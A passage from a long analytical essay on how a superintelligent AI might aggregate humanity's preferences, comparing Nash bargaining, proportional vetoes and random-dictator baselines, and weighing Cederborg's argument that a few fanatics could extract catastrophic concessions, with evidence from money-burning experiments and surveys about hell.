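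People removed from the negotiation no longer have a floor, and the others can then bargain over what happens to them. Cederborg considers a two-person negotiation between Bob, who regards half of humanity as heretics, and an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible. Suppose the altruist judges the result by average welfare, life without the AI is worth 0.2 to everyone, and the AI can raise the non-heretics to 1. The altruist would then accept anything down to −0.6 for the heretics. If life without the AI were worth −1, the altruist would accept −3. The altruist protects the heretics somewhat, but much less than their own veto would.

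Dalrymple's wording suggests a way to avoid removing anyone, since he asks only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements. For example, the AI could minimize the largest shortfall below anyone's floor. If the floors were 0.3 for ordinary people and 0.45 for the fanatic, this would give a conceded share of about 77% and leave everyone 0.067 below their floor. But a fanatic with a floor of 0.35 would get only 70%, so the more demanding fanatic does better. Comparing shortfalls also requires a common unit of utility, which Nash's rule does not need.

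Whichever method the designers choose, they decide before the bargaining starts whose refusal counts. The result may be a fair bargain among the people they admit, but nobody outside that group has agreed to it.

### Blocking in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a way to limit vetoes without excluding anyone. Under his proportional veto, which dates from 1981, a group can rule out a share of the options that matches its share of the population. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives the exact definition. With *n* people and *m* options, a group of *k* people can veto

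⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, which is the largest whole number below *mk*/*n*. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer every option in some set *B* to it, and if they have enough vetoes to rule out everything outside *B*. The options that no group blocks form the veto core. Moulin proved that there is always at least one.

The hundred-person case has four options if extinction counts as one. The fanatic's share is 0.04 of an option, so they have no veto. The ordinary people's share is 3.96, which gives them three vetoes, enough to block everything except Plenty. This holds however highly the fanatic rates extinction. A lone antinatalist or negative utilitarian could not block Plenty either.

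Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, extend the idea to an unlimited number of options, such as all the statements a language model might write for a divided group. They measure a set of options by the probability that the model would produce one of them. If 30% of the people all prefer the same set, with a probability of more than 70%, to some statement, they can block that statement. (A small margin of error makes blocking slightly harder.)

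A simple procedure shows why something always survives. Each of the *n* people in turn strikes out their least favourite remaining options until they have removed just under 1/*n* of the total, so a little is left at the end. Suppose 30% of the people all preferred the same 71% of the options to one that was left. Together they struck out almost 30% of the total, but only 29% lies outside their preferred set. At least one of them must have struck out an option from that set while one they liked less remained, which contradicts the rule that each person strikes out their least favourite first.

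Chooi and colleagues compare this with Schulze's voting method, a Condorcet method that the Habermas Machine uses to choose between statements. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters have no preference among the neutral ones. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under Schulze's method, but under the proportional veto any minority with clearly more than 1% of the population can block it. In simulations with opinions ChatGPT generated for invented people, Schulze's method sometimes chose statements that were well outside the veto core.

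The proportional veto can also stop Cederborg's majority of 51%, who would find it "sort of nice" to hurt everyone else. Suppose that there are three options and only one harms the minority. The minority can block the harmful option because it prefers the other two, which make up two thirds of the options, and it needs to prefer only 51%. The majority can't block a harmless option because it would need to prefer more than 49% of the options to that one, and it prefers only the harmful option, which is a third of them.

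This protection depends on how the rule weights the options. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules that weight each option by how often it appears among people's top *k* choices. If *k* covers all the options, every option has equal weight, as in Moulin's version. If *k* is 1, an option's weight is the share of people who rank it first. The harmful option then has a weight of 51%, so the minority can no longer block it, while the majority can block both of the others. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes the choice of *k* as a trade-off between majority power and minority protection.

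A stronger guarantee could again leave no acceptable outcome. In Moulin's version, a group can block an option only if its members all prefer the same set of options to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a version in which each member must prefer enough options to the blocked one, but those options can differ between members. Two people who rank three options in opposite orders can then block all three. Each blocks their own last choice, and together they block the middle one, because each prefers a different option to it.

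Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so it ignores how much people care. Someone facing torture gets no more vetoes than someone choosing between two pleasant futures. The rule also gives a single person little protection against a large group. Someone hated by a million others can veto only about a millionth of the options, and far more than that may make their life worse than death. The million can veto everything except roughly the millionth of the options that they like best. The same person kept 10% of a good life under Nash's rule with extinction as the disagreement point.

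## When failure to agree means a randomly chosen dictator

When everyone bargains from extinction, a single person who would welcome extinction can prevent any agreement. A lottery gives each person some influence without giving anyone a veto. Suppose that if talks fail, the AI draws one person at random and does whatever that person most wants. With *n* people, person *i*'s disagreement payoff is the average of what *i* would get from each person's choice:

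*dᵢ* = (*uᵢ*(*b₁*) + … + *uᵢ*(*bₙ*)) / *n*,

where *bⱼ* is the outcome that person *j* would choose as dictator. These payoffs make up the random-dictator point.

The AI could hold this lottery, so at least one agreement always meets every person's floor. An antinatalist in a group of a hundred adds a 1% chance of extinction to the lottery but cannot insist on extinction. Gregg and Jeff, whose opposite hatreds rule out every Pareto improvement on the world without superintelligence, cannot block every agreement either. The drawback is that each person's floor now depends on what everyone else would do to them as dictator.

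### The moral parliament

This disagreement point comes from work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. For example, a person who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong still has to decide what to have for dinner. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom described the idea briefly in 2009, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed it further.

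In the paper's example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and want the linguine. Another 10 count the welfare of all animals and want the curry, and the remaining 20 believe eating pork is always forbidden. If the option with the most votes won, a large enough bloc could ignore everyone else.

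Newberry and Ord therefore propose that an option's chance of winning equal its share of the votes. A vote for pork pie then creates a real risk that it will win, so the 60 delegates who oppose it have a reason to offer its supporters something in return. The ten who object to eating clams can bargain in the same way. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which nobody strongly opposes.

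Their proposal also includes a deception that Bostrom had suggested. The delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise while avoiding the risk that a lottery picks something almost everyone hates.

Newberry and Ord distinguish their method from a random dictatorship because a delegate may vote for a compromise. But without a deal, each delegate would vote for its own favourite, and the lottery the delegates expect would be the same as a random dictatorship. For that reason, a commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 online discussion, called random dictatorship a fairly natural disagreement point.

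An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how much both sides can gain by bargaining when the alternative is a randomly chosen dictator. Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate money to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

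If either theory decides everything, it gets 10 and the other gets −10, so tossing a coin to pick which one decides gives each an expected payoff of 0. If Jenny instead lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, both theories get 9. Nash's rule selects this compromise. Tossing a separate coin for each decision would also have given both theories an expected payoff of 0, because it would have ruled out trading a concession on one decision for a concession on the other.

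### From theories to people

On Arbital, Yudkowsky refers to Bostrom's parliament when explaining why CEV need not follow the majority. In the parliament, a small group that cares strongly about one question can use much of its limited influence on that question. Cederborg examines a version of CEV in which billions of delegates, one for each person, negotiate over what the AI should do.

The change from theories to people matters because a person, unlike a moral theory, might suffer when their delegate loses. Kira can also assign zero credence, and so no delegates, to a theory that recommends torture, whereas a parliament of humanity has a delegate for every person who wants torture.

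The lottery also gives people a power that few have ever had. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of disagreement, in which each person falls back on their outside options. The lone fanatic in the hundred-person case could not impose hell on the other 99 people without the AI, so hell is not an outside option for them. The random-dictator point assumes that the fanatic might get to impose hell, so the others have to compensate the fanatic for not imposing it.

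The lottery gives almost no protection to someone whom a million others hate. Suppose the AI can give this person anything from a good life, worth 1, to a torment worth −100, and the haters' satisfaction rises in proportion to the person's loss. Each hater would choose the torment, so the person's disagreement payoff is about −99.9999. Any agreement better for the person would be worse for the haters, so all three bargaining rules leave the lottery as it is.

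Wojtowicz and colleagues note a similar weakness in using random dictatorship to choose how a language model behaves. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but the method can satisfy a majority's weak preferences even when doing so greatly harms a minority.

Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, compare what different procedures guarantee a person if everyone else is hostile. With three people and six outcomes, random dictatorship guarantees each person only a 1/3 chance of their favourite outcome, and at worst they have a 2/3 chance of their least favourite. If each person instead vetoes one outcome and the group then draws from the rest at random, everyone can rule out their least favourite. At worst, a person gets an equal chance of their second-, third- and fourth-worst outcomes.

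Bogomolnaia and colleagues think vetoes suit decisions such as an expensive infrastructure project or an appointment for life, while a random dictatorship suits dividing time between activities. Deciding what a superintelligence will do forever looks much more like an appointment for life. But everyone can have a veto only if there are more outcomes than people. Otherwise, the best guarantee that treats all people and all outcomes alike is an equal chance of every outcome, including the worst.

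### Cederborg's argument

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that a parliament of this kind could lead to a catastrophe for almost everyone, even if the AI worked exactly as intended. The argument has five premises:

1. Each delegate represents one person perfectly, so mistakes about what people want play no part.
2. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible.
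3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. The delegates have to bargain as though a lottery will settle the vote, so even a few votes for the maximum punishment carry some chance of it.
5. Most heretics would rather accept the lesser punishment than face that chance.

Most delegates will therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which then wins. Cederborg says the only limit on how bad this punishment can be is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In his illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, then subjects them to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

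Cederborg assumes a single vote, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes can produce a cycle. In a standard example from Newberry and Ord, three equal groups rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A single vote on everything avoids this and gives the delegates more to trade, but it also lets the fanatics bargain over the whole future at once.

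Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail by delegates, but that would not stop these fanatics. A delegate who votes for the maximum punishment because a fanatic sincerely wants it is not blackmailing anyone.

The heretics' delegates make concessions because they mistakenly believe that the vote will otherwise be decided by lottery. If they had all voted for the outcome they liked best, it would have won by a huge margin. Designers could tell the delegates the truth, but the result would be majority rule, which has its own dangers for minorities. Cederborg would instead restrict the AI's use of people's preferences about one another.

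Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note on Arbital. He calls people who sincerely want to invert others' wishes "spoilants", and says that they gain outsized power if most people's utilities have "negative skew", meaning that the same resources can do much more harm than good. His example, with 1% fanatics, matches the hundred-person case when R is 100. As dictators, 99 people would choose Plenty and one would choose Hell, so an ordinary person's floor is

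0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Full Concession gives that person 0, which is slightly better than the lottery. Yudkowsky concludes that the fanatics can "steal the entire future", and he considers this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who cannot reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

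### What the floor permits and what the rules choose

Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that ordinary people could accept giving up everything, but not that they would have to. The fanatic's floor is 0.01, from a 1% chance of Hell, so a conceded share of 2% would be enough for the fanatic. When R is 100, both sides can accept any share between 2% and 100%, and the outcome depends on the bargaining rule.

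An ordinary person's floor is 0.99 − R/100, so Nash's rule maximises

((1 + R)/100 − *t*)⁹⁹ × (*t*/2 − 0.01).

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

*t* = 0.0198 + (1 + R)/10,000.

The conceded share is therefore 3% when R is 100 and 12% when R is 1,000. It reaches 100% when R is 9,801.

More generally, let *f* be the proportion of fanatics, and suppose that they all want the same things and exempt one another. Full Concession becomes acceptable to the others when R reaches (1 − *f*)/*f*, but Nash's rule chooses it only when R reaches the square of that number. For small *f*, the thresholds are about 1/*f* and 1/*f*². The second threshold is squared because *f* determines both the chance of Hell in the lottery and the fanatics' weight in the Nash product.

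| Proportion of fanatics | R at which full Concession becomes acceptable | R at which Nash's rule chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 1 in a million | About 10⁶ | About 10¹² |

Some commenters in the 2014 discussion doubted that the number of delegates should count twice. One argued that the lottery already favours theories with more delegates, so the theories should then bargain as equals. If the two camps in the hundred-person case bargained as equals, the conceded share would be 51.5% when R is 100 and would reach 100% when R is only 197. Nash's rule resists a small group of fanatics mainly because it gives every ordinary person a separate factor in the product.

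Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain, concedes much more to the fanatic. When R is 100, an ordinary person could get at most 0.98 and the fanatic slightly more than 0.5, and the conceded share is 51%. When R is 1,000, the share is 92%.

The egalitarian rule does even worse as R grows. When R is 1,000, an ordinary person's floor is −9.01 and the fanatic could gain at most about half a unit. Because the rule equalizes gains, ordinary people also gain only about half a unit. They end up with Concession and a 0.85% chance of Hell, which is worth about −8.5. That figure depends on how the designers scale the payoffs, but on these scales the rule leaves almost everyone far worse off than dead.

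Only the victims' dread of Hell changes across these calculations; the fanatic's payoffs stay the same. Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament resists fanaticism, which in philosophy means letting enormous stakes dominate a decision, because a theory can't gain influence just by treating more decisions as high-stakes. That is a good defence against a delegate who exaggerates, but here the fanatic gains influence because the stakes are high for everyone else.

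### A punishment worse than death

Full Concession leaves ordinary people no worse off than dead, but Cederborg's lesser punishment is far worse than death. We can represent that punishment with an added outcome, Punishment, worth −10 to each ordinary person and 0.9 to the fanatic. Once R reaches 1,099, ordinary people would accept Punishment for certain over the lottery, because their floor is then −10.

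| R | Ordinary person's floor | Payoff under Nash's rule | Payoff under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.88 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 0 | −8.0 |
| 100,000 | −999.01 | 0 | −9.8 |
| 250,000 | −2,499.01 | −10 | −9.9 |

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, ordinary people end up worse off than dead once R passes about 446. When R is 10,000, they get −8. That outcome still gives them 91% of their largest possible gain, because most of that gain comes from escaping the lottery. The fanatic also gets 91%, so the bargain is even by the rule's measure.

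Nash's rule stays at Concession from an R of 9,801 to about 121,000. Above that, it mixes in some Punishment, and from about 221,000 it chooses Punishment for certain. A fanatic in a much larger population would need a far higher R to get the same result. In the hundred-person case, then, Cederborg's conclusion holds under both rules if Hell is bad enough, but how bad it has to be differs enormously between them.

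### Starting from everyone's worst outcome

A commenter in the 2014 discussion suggested starting from the anti-utopia point, where every theory gets its worst payoff, and giving more bargaining power to theories with more support. In the hundred-person case, each ordinary person's worst payoff is −R, from Hell, and the fanatic's is 0, from Plenty. No single outcome gives everyone their worst payoff, so the AI could not produce this point, but it can still serve as the baseline from which the bargaining rules measure gains.

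Nash's rule now maximises (1 + R − *t*)⁹⁹ × *t*/2, which gives *t* = (1 + R)/100. The conceded share is 10% when R is 9 and reaches 100% when R is 99, whereas with the random-dictator point R had to be 9,801 for the share to reach 100%. The threshold is lower because ordinary people now bargain as though failed talks would make Hell certain, instead of giving it a 1% chance. If Punishment is available, Nash's rule selects it with certainty once R reaches about 2,240, roughly a hundredth of the earlier threshold.

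Both thresholds for full Concession also follow from a general condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive. Suppose that a majority with total weight *p₁* prefers option A and a minority with weight *p₂* prefers option B. When only these options and lotteries over them are available, Nash's rule chooses B outright if

*p₂*/*p₁* > [(*u₁*(A) − *u₁*(B)) / (*u₁*(B) − *d₁*)] × [(*u₂*(B) − *d₂*) / (*u₂*(B) − *u₂*(A))].

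A very low *d₁* makes the first bracket small, so a minority with little weight can win. With Plenty as A and Concession as B, the condition holds above 9,801 if the disagreement point is the random dictator, and above 99 if it is the anti-utopia. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases meet the condition, since that depends partly on which disagreement point one uses.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives an even worse result when bargaining starts from the anti-utopia point. Hell does not push anyone below this point, so the rule now treats certain Hell as the fanatic's best attainable outcome. If Punishment is unavailable and R is 100, the agreement includes a 33% chance of Hell. The fanatic could never get more than a 1% chance when bargaining started from the random-dictator point.

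Designers could also restrict the dictator to outcomes that nobody considers worse than extinction, as Dalrymple does. The fanatic would then have to choose Concession instead of Hell, and the lottery would be worth 0.99 to an ordinary person and 0.005 to the fanatic. No agreement is better for both, so all three rules would give a conceded share of 1%, however bad Hell was. But extinction would be the floor again, and anyone who would rather everyone died would regain a veto.

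### How bad Hell can be

If utilities have no lower limit, a bad enough Hell can outweigh any probability, however small. One fanatic among eight billion people could then obtain full Concession under Nash's rule, if the AI could create a terrible enough outcome. If the AI's options got worse without limit, the ordinary people's disagreement payoff might be minus infinity, leaving the rules no baseline for measuring gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid these problems by assuming payoffs are bounded.

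They report that philosophers disagree about how to deal with tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. Some conclude that utilities must be bounded, while others think a person may treat a sufficiently outlandish possibility as having no chance. The delegates in this parliament can't take the second approach, because they know from the rules that each vote has some chance of deciding the outcome.

A limit on how bad anyone can consider a fate would prevent small groups of fanatics from obtaining full Concession. If nobody could consider any fate more than 1,000 times as bad as a very good life is good, fanatics would have to be at least 1 in 1,001 of the population to make full Concession acceptable, and at least about 1 in 33 to obtain it under Nash's rule. With eight billion people, a lone fanatic would need an R of about 6 × 10¹⁹ to obtain it under that rule.

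But the bound would limit only how bad the lesser punishment is relative to the worst one. Fanatics who make up 1% of the population can impose an expected loss of up to 1% of the distance between Plenty and Hell. If Hell is the worst thing a superintelligence can devise, an outcome a hundredth of the way there might still be worse than anything that has ever happened to anyone.

R is hard to estimate from ordinary life, where people accept risks of injury and death but not of anything like Hell. Someone with an R of 9,801 would prefer a gamble between Hell and Plenty to certain extinction only if the chance of Hell were at most 1 in 9,802. Many people might refuse even a much smaller chance of endless torture. Others might take the gamble, particularly if they cared a great deal about living or about their families' future.

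Yudkowsky's figure of 100 is an illustration, and the negative skew behind it is an assumption. An AI that could invent new torments might also invent far better lives. R is a ratio, so if Plenty became ten times as good while Hell stayed the same, R would fall by a factor of ten. People who think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good might put R close to 1. In the hundred-person case, the share conceded to the fanatic would then be only 2%.

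But a person who would be content with a comfortable life gains little from such improvements and can still be hurt very badly, so the AI's growing abilities would raise R for them. Negative skew therefore seems plausible for many people, but it may not hold for everyone, and the differences between people can matter as much as the average.

### Who has to accept the deal

Suppose 98 of the ordinary people have an R of 10,000 but the other has an R of only 10. This person's floor is 0.89, so they will reject any conceded share above 11%. All ordinary people lose equally from Concession, so no agreement can concede more than 11%, and one person who is not very afraid of Hell protects the other 98. The fanatic could avoid this limit by exempting that person from the concession, if the AI could tailor the agreement.

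A parliament doesn't necessarily give anyone this protection. Cederborg's argument requires only that most of the heretics vote for the lesser punishment, which then applies to all of them. Bostrom admitted that his proposal was "far from a complete formal model", and it doesn't specify whether a deal needs everyone's consent. If a majority is enough, bold people could face a punishment they consider worse than the lottery.

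The argument also depends on the fanatics being willing to accept something less than Hell. Suppose the lone fanatic accepts no substitute, so only Plenty and Hell are available. The random-dictator lottery is then Pareto efficient, and all three bargaining rules keep its 1% chance of Hell. But in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the delegates would vote 99 to 1 for Plenty, and the option with the most votes wins. This fanatic would get nothing, whereas one willing to settle for Punishment might get it.

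## How common fanatical preferences are and whether reflection would remove them

The hundred-person case has one fanatic because 1% is a convenient figure. Nobody has measured the real proportion, and doing so would be hard because a fanatic has to want the harm sincerely and still want it after learning all the facts. Researchers have measured two simpler things: how often people destroy each other's money in a laboratory, and how many say in surveys that somebody deserves endless pain.

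### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people would give up their own money to make others poorer. Their 116 participants played in groups of four. The players first placed bets, which made some richer than others. The two players in each group whose surnames came first alphabetically also got larger stakes and a gift, and everyone could see this. By the final stage, these favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money, at a price of between 2% and 25% of the amount burned. Players chose anonymously and only once, and nobody could earn anything by burning.

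In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5% of players burned other players' money, which purely selfish players would never do, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Burning began to fall noticeably only at a price of 25%, which the researchers had expected to put most people off. Misunderstanding explains little of this. Among players who seemed to understand the rules, those given an extra spoken explanation were less likely to burn (58% instead of 67%), but the amount burned was larger.

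Most players burned at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's. Players who had received no gifts cared whether others had won their money by betting or been given it, while those who had received gifts seem to have burned money partly because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reports an experiment in which one player was chosen at random after everyone had decided, and only that player's decisions took effect. This is a small random dictatorship, and it weakens the motive for revenge, because a player whose choice counts has lost nothing to the others. Almost half of the players still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

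Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, also removed the motive of reducing inequality. Two players each received money and, over repeated rounds, decided at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. When random losses could hide what a player had done, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When the victim could see who was responsible, destruction soon became rare. The two economists attribute the decline to fear of retaliation, not kindness, in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016).

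As Halliday (2010) points out, destroying money in this game cost the destroyer nothing, so we cannot infer from the 40% what anyone would have paid to do it. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, added a cost and let people play only once. Players destroyed more when chance might have destroyed the other person's money anyway, perhaps because they felt less responsible for the loss.

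Burning a stranger's £5 is much milder than wanting them tortured. The stakes were small, nobody suffered much, and some of the burning narrowed a wealth gap, which an AI could do instead by making the poorer person richer. But mild ill will can do serious damage under Nash's rule if enough people direct it at the same person. In the earlier example, a million haters took away 90% of someone's good life, although each valued the punishment at only a hundred-thousandth of a good life. That fraction is worth roughly £50 to a person who would want £50 to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The laboratory players paid less than that, but they were hurting strangers they had no particular reason to hate.

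A commenter who debated these questions with Cederborg cited survey figures that involve a larger sacrifice. Over 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two, and over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Someone who takes one punch to inflict two bears 50% of the harm they inflict, while the highest price in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment was 25%. But it is easy to agree to this on a questionnaire, because respondents don't have to take the punch.

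### Surveys about hell

The most direct evidence on endless punishment comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed responses from the 1,084 who passed attention checks and other data-quality tests. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The other two were that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the participant would create such a system if they could.

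Many people answered inconsistently, so Althaus and co-authors counted only those who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said in answer to another question that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it didn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
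| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Random clicking would not produce these figures. "Forever" was one of eleven possible durations, and three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, so someone choosing at random would meet all the conditions only about 4% of the time. But someone who rushed and always picked the harshest answer would meet them all. Althaus and co-authors suspect that many participants read the questions as little more than "Evil people: Yay or boo?"

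In the sample from Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and just 10.5% met all the conditions. Only 13% of the people surveyed there had passed the quality checks. The online samples were not representative either. Among American participants, 39% of those from one recruitment service were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of those from another. The lower figure is much closer to the one in representative surveys.

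Belief in hell is far more common than these preferences, but it is different from wanting people to create one. Christianity and Islam, with about 4.4 billion followers combined, both teach that hell exists, but they reserve judgment for God. Most believers would probably regard a man-made hell as blasphemy, and according to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed one. Many Christians think that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned will cease to exist instead of suffering forever. People can also want a hell without believing in one. The British and Chinese samples were mostly atheist or agnostic, and their rates were in the same ranges as those of the more religious countries. Some believers may also have read the first statement as asking whether hell is just, without picturing anyone building it.

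Few of these participants went nearly as far as the fanatic in the hundred-person case, who wants everyone else in Hell. More than half said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more. One per cent is about 80 million people, but a person who would condemn 1% is mainly a danger to a minority, like the million haters. Suppose that 11% of eight billion people hated the same person and nobody else minded what happened to that person. Under Nash's rule with extinction as the disagreement point, the hated person would keep only a tenth of a good life if each hater valued the punishment at about a hundred-millionth of a good life. In reality, people disagree about who is evil, and most of those they condemn have friends.

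None of the three statements mentioned a downside, so participants may have agreed with things they wouldn't act on. Althaus and co-authors hope that few would act on their answers, but they also point out that a powerful AI could make acting almost as easy as answering, by asking people what they want and then doing it. Someone who would never build a torture chamber might not object if an AI offered to run one out of sight.

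History provides evidence of what people will make great sacrifices to do. The essay uses "ideological fanatic" for someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including violence. According to the essay, this kind of fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Tens of thousands of people travelled from over eighty countries to join ISIS. But a person who kills for a future utopia may place no value on the deaths themselves, and some members of such movements are conformists or opportunists. The number of ideological fanatics is therefore a poor guide to how many people would, on reflection, value someone's torment.

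### Would hatred survive better knowledge?

We could measure everyone's present wishes perfectly and still not know how many would survive extrapolation under CEV. There are good reasons to expect many to disappear. Someone who thinks God commands the punishment of heretics might stop wanting it after learning that no such God exists. In an older online debate about CEV, one participant argued that if most of humanity wanted to kill the rest, the wish would probably rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning, and extrapolation would remove it. The participant also argued that people whom no evidence could move would have no defined volition, so the AI would leave them out. An opponent replied that this might describe many millions of religious believers, and that people who feared being left out would have a reason to build a rival AI.

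Status is another possible source of hatred. If morality works largely as a status game, as Dai suggested, people may condemn outsiders to gain status in their own group, and they might lose interest in doing so once they recognized this motive.

The money-burning experiments fit neither explanation very well. Zizzo and Oswald's players knew how everyone had got their money, so it is hard to think of a fact that would have changed their minds. Abbink and Sadrieh's players destroyed more when nobody could tell who had done it, so they were not trying to impress an audience. A person may also care about being ahead of others without wanting anyone to know. Althaus agrees that such zero-sum contests could become more common as scarcity declines, and adds that future disagreements may be much more about what people value for its own sake.

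Reflection does restrain some people. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists he would never want to act on it. His knowledge of how brains produce behaviour seems to be part of the reason. Althaus and co-authors mention him to show how deep the impulse goes, and they doubt that the same knowledge would restrain everyone.

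The essay gives another reason to doubt that reflection would remove fanatical preferences. Extrapolation makes people more like those they wish to be, and a zealot may wish to be more zealous. In the essay's example, the leader of a theocratic state gets a superintelligent AI in 2040, after decades of torturing and executing dissidents. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and it is far from obvious that he would want to be convinced. In the World Values Survey, over 90% of people in Pakistan and over 50% in Iran agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 30% of Americans say they would keep a religious belief that conflicted with science.

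Those answers do not show what the same people would say after learning much more, which may depend heavily on how the designers define the extrapolation. The essay suggests that some fanatics might welcome a neutral procedure, because people who are sure they are right should expect more knowledge to confirm it. Yudkowsky once argued that terrorists careful enough to build an aligned superintelligence would probably also be humble enough to include the whole world in the extrapolation. Althaus and his co-authors reply that terrorists could steal the technology without having that humility.

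### A moral reaction with no belief behind it

Cederborg's argument does not require anyone to be mistaken about the facts. His example is Bob, who would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects its duty to punish heretics. Cederborg builds Bob's preference from common moral reactions, though the combination may be rare. Most of us would condemn a trained firefighter who walked away from a burning building with people inside, or someone who saw a terrible crime and could safely have called the police but didn't bother. People often think less of someone for being friendly with a bad person. Many also care who holds power, regardless of what they would get under each ruler.

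On this account, Bob judges the AI unethical by reacting directly to what it failed to do, as he might react to a murder. If he doesn't infer that judgment from a belief about the world, there is no such belief for better evidence to correct.

The commenter who had cited the survey figures objected that Bob already lives among unpunished heretics. The commenter also argued that Bob would have no complaint about the AI if there were no heretics, so his complaint looks like a means to some other end, and that heresy might mean nothing to someone who knew the true nature of the universe. Cederborg replied that heretics go unpunished with or without the AI, but only one of those worlds is controlled by an AI that neglects its duty, and Bob minds that for its own sake.

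They also disagreed about how Bob would react if there were an objectively correct morality and he learned that his values conflicted with it. Cederborg thinks Bob might stop calling the AI unethical, say instead that it conflicted with his values, and object to it just as strongly. This seems right for a Bob who doesn't much care whether his values are objectively correct. But many religious people care about that a great deal, since they follow their code because they believe it is true, and they would be more likely to change their minds.

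The commenter attached rough probabilities to three ways out, with the warning that they were neither stable nor precise:

- 20% that views like Bob's would not survive extrapolation;
- 50% that some Pareto improvements would be compatible with them, for example because the AI could create a successor that was unable to punish anyone;
- 80% that a parliament of extrapolated minds, with complete knowledge and endless time to reflect, would carry out some ingenious solution.

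The commenter also estimated a 20% chance that people like Bob leave no Pareto improvements. If the three ways out were independent, the chance that all three fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The 20% estimate makes sense if they tend to fail together, as they would if Bob's view were very rigid.

Even this critic thought Bob's reaction was four times as likely to survive reflection as not. Most of the optimism came from the 80% figure, which is the hardest to defend. Cederborg answered that if one person demands something and another refuses it, a cleverer AI will only be more certain that no plan satisfies both. The delegates would also receive the list of permitted plans before negotiating, so they could not invent new ones. The commenter gave these probabilities before accepting Cederborg's argument against Dalrymple's baseline.

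Cederborg considers it a very bad idea for designers to adjust the extrapolation until the extrapolated Bob is harmless. The same procedure would apply to everyone, so an adjustment that rewrites Bob's morality could have unforeseen effects on other people's. And if Bob would be horrified by the person he became, it is doubtful whether the AI would be following his volition at all.

### How many fanatics have to change

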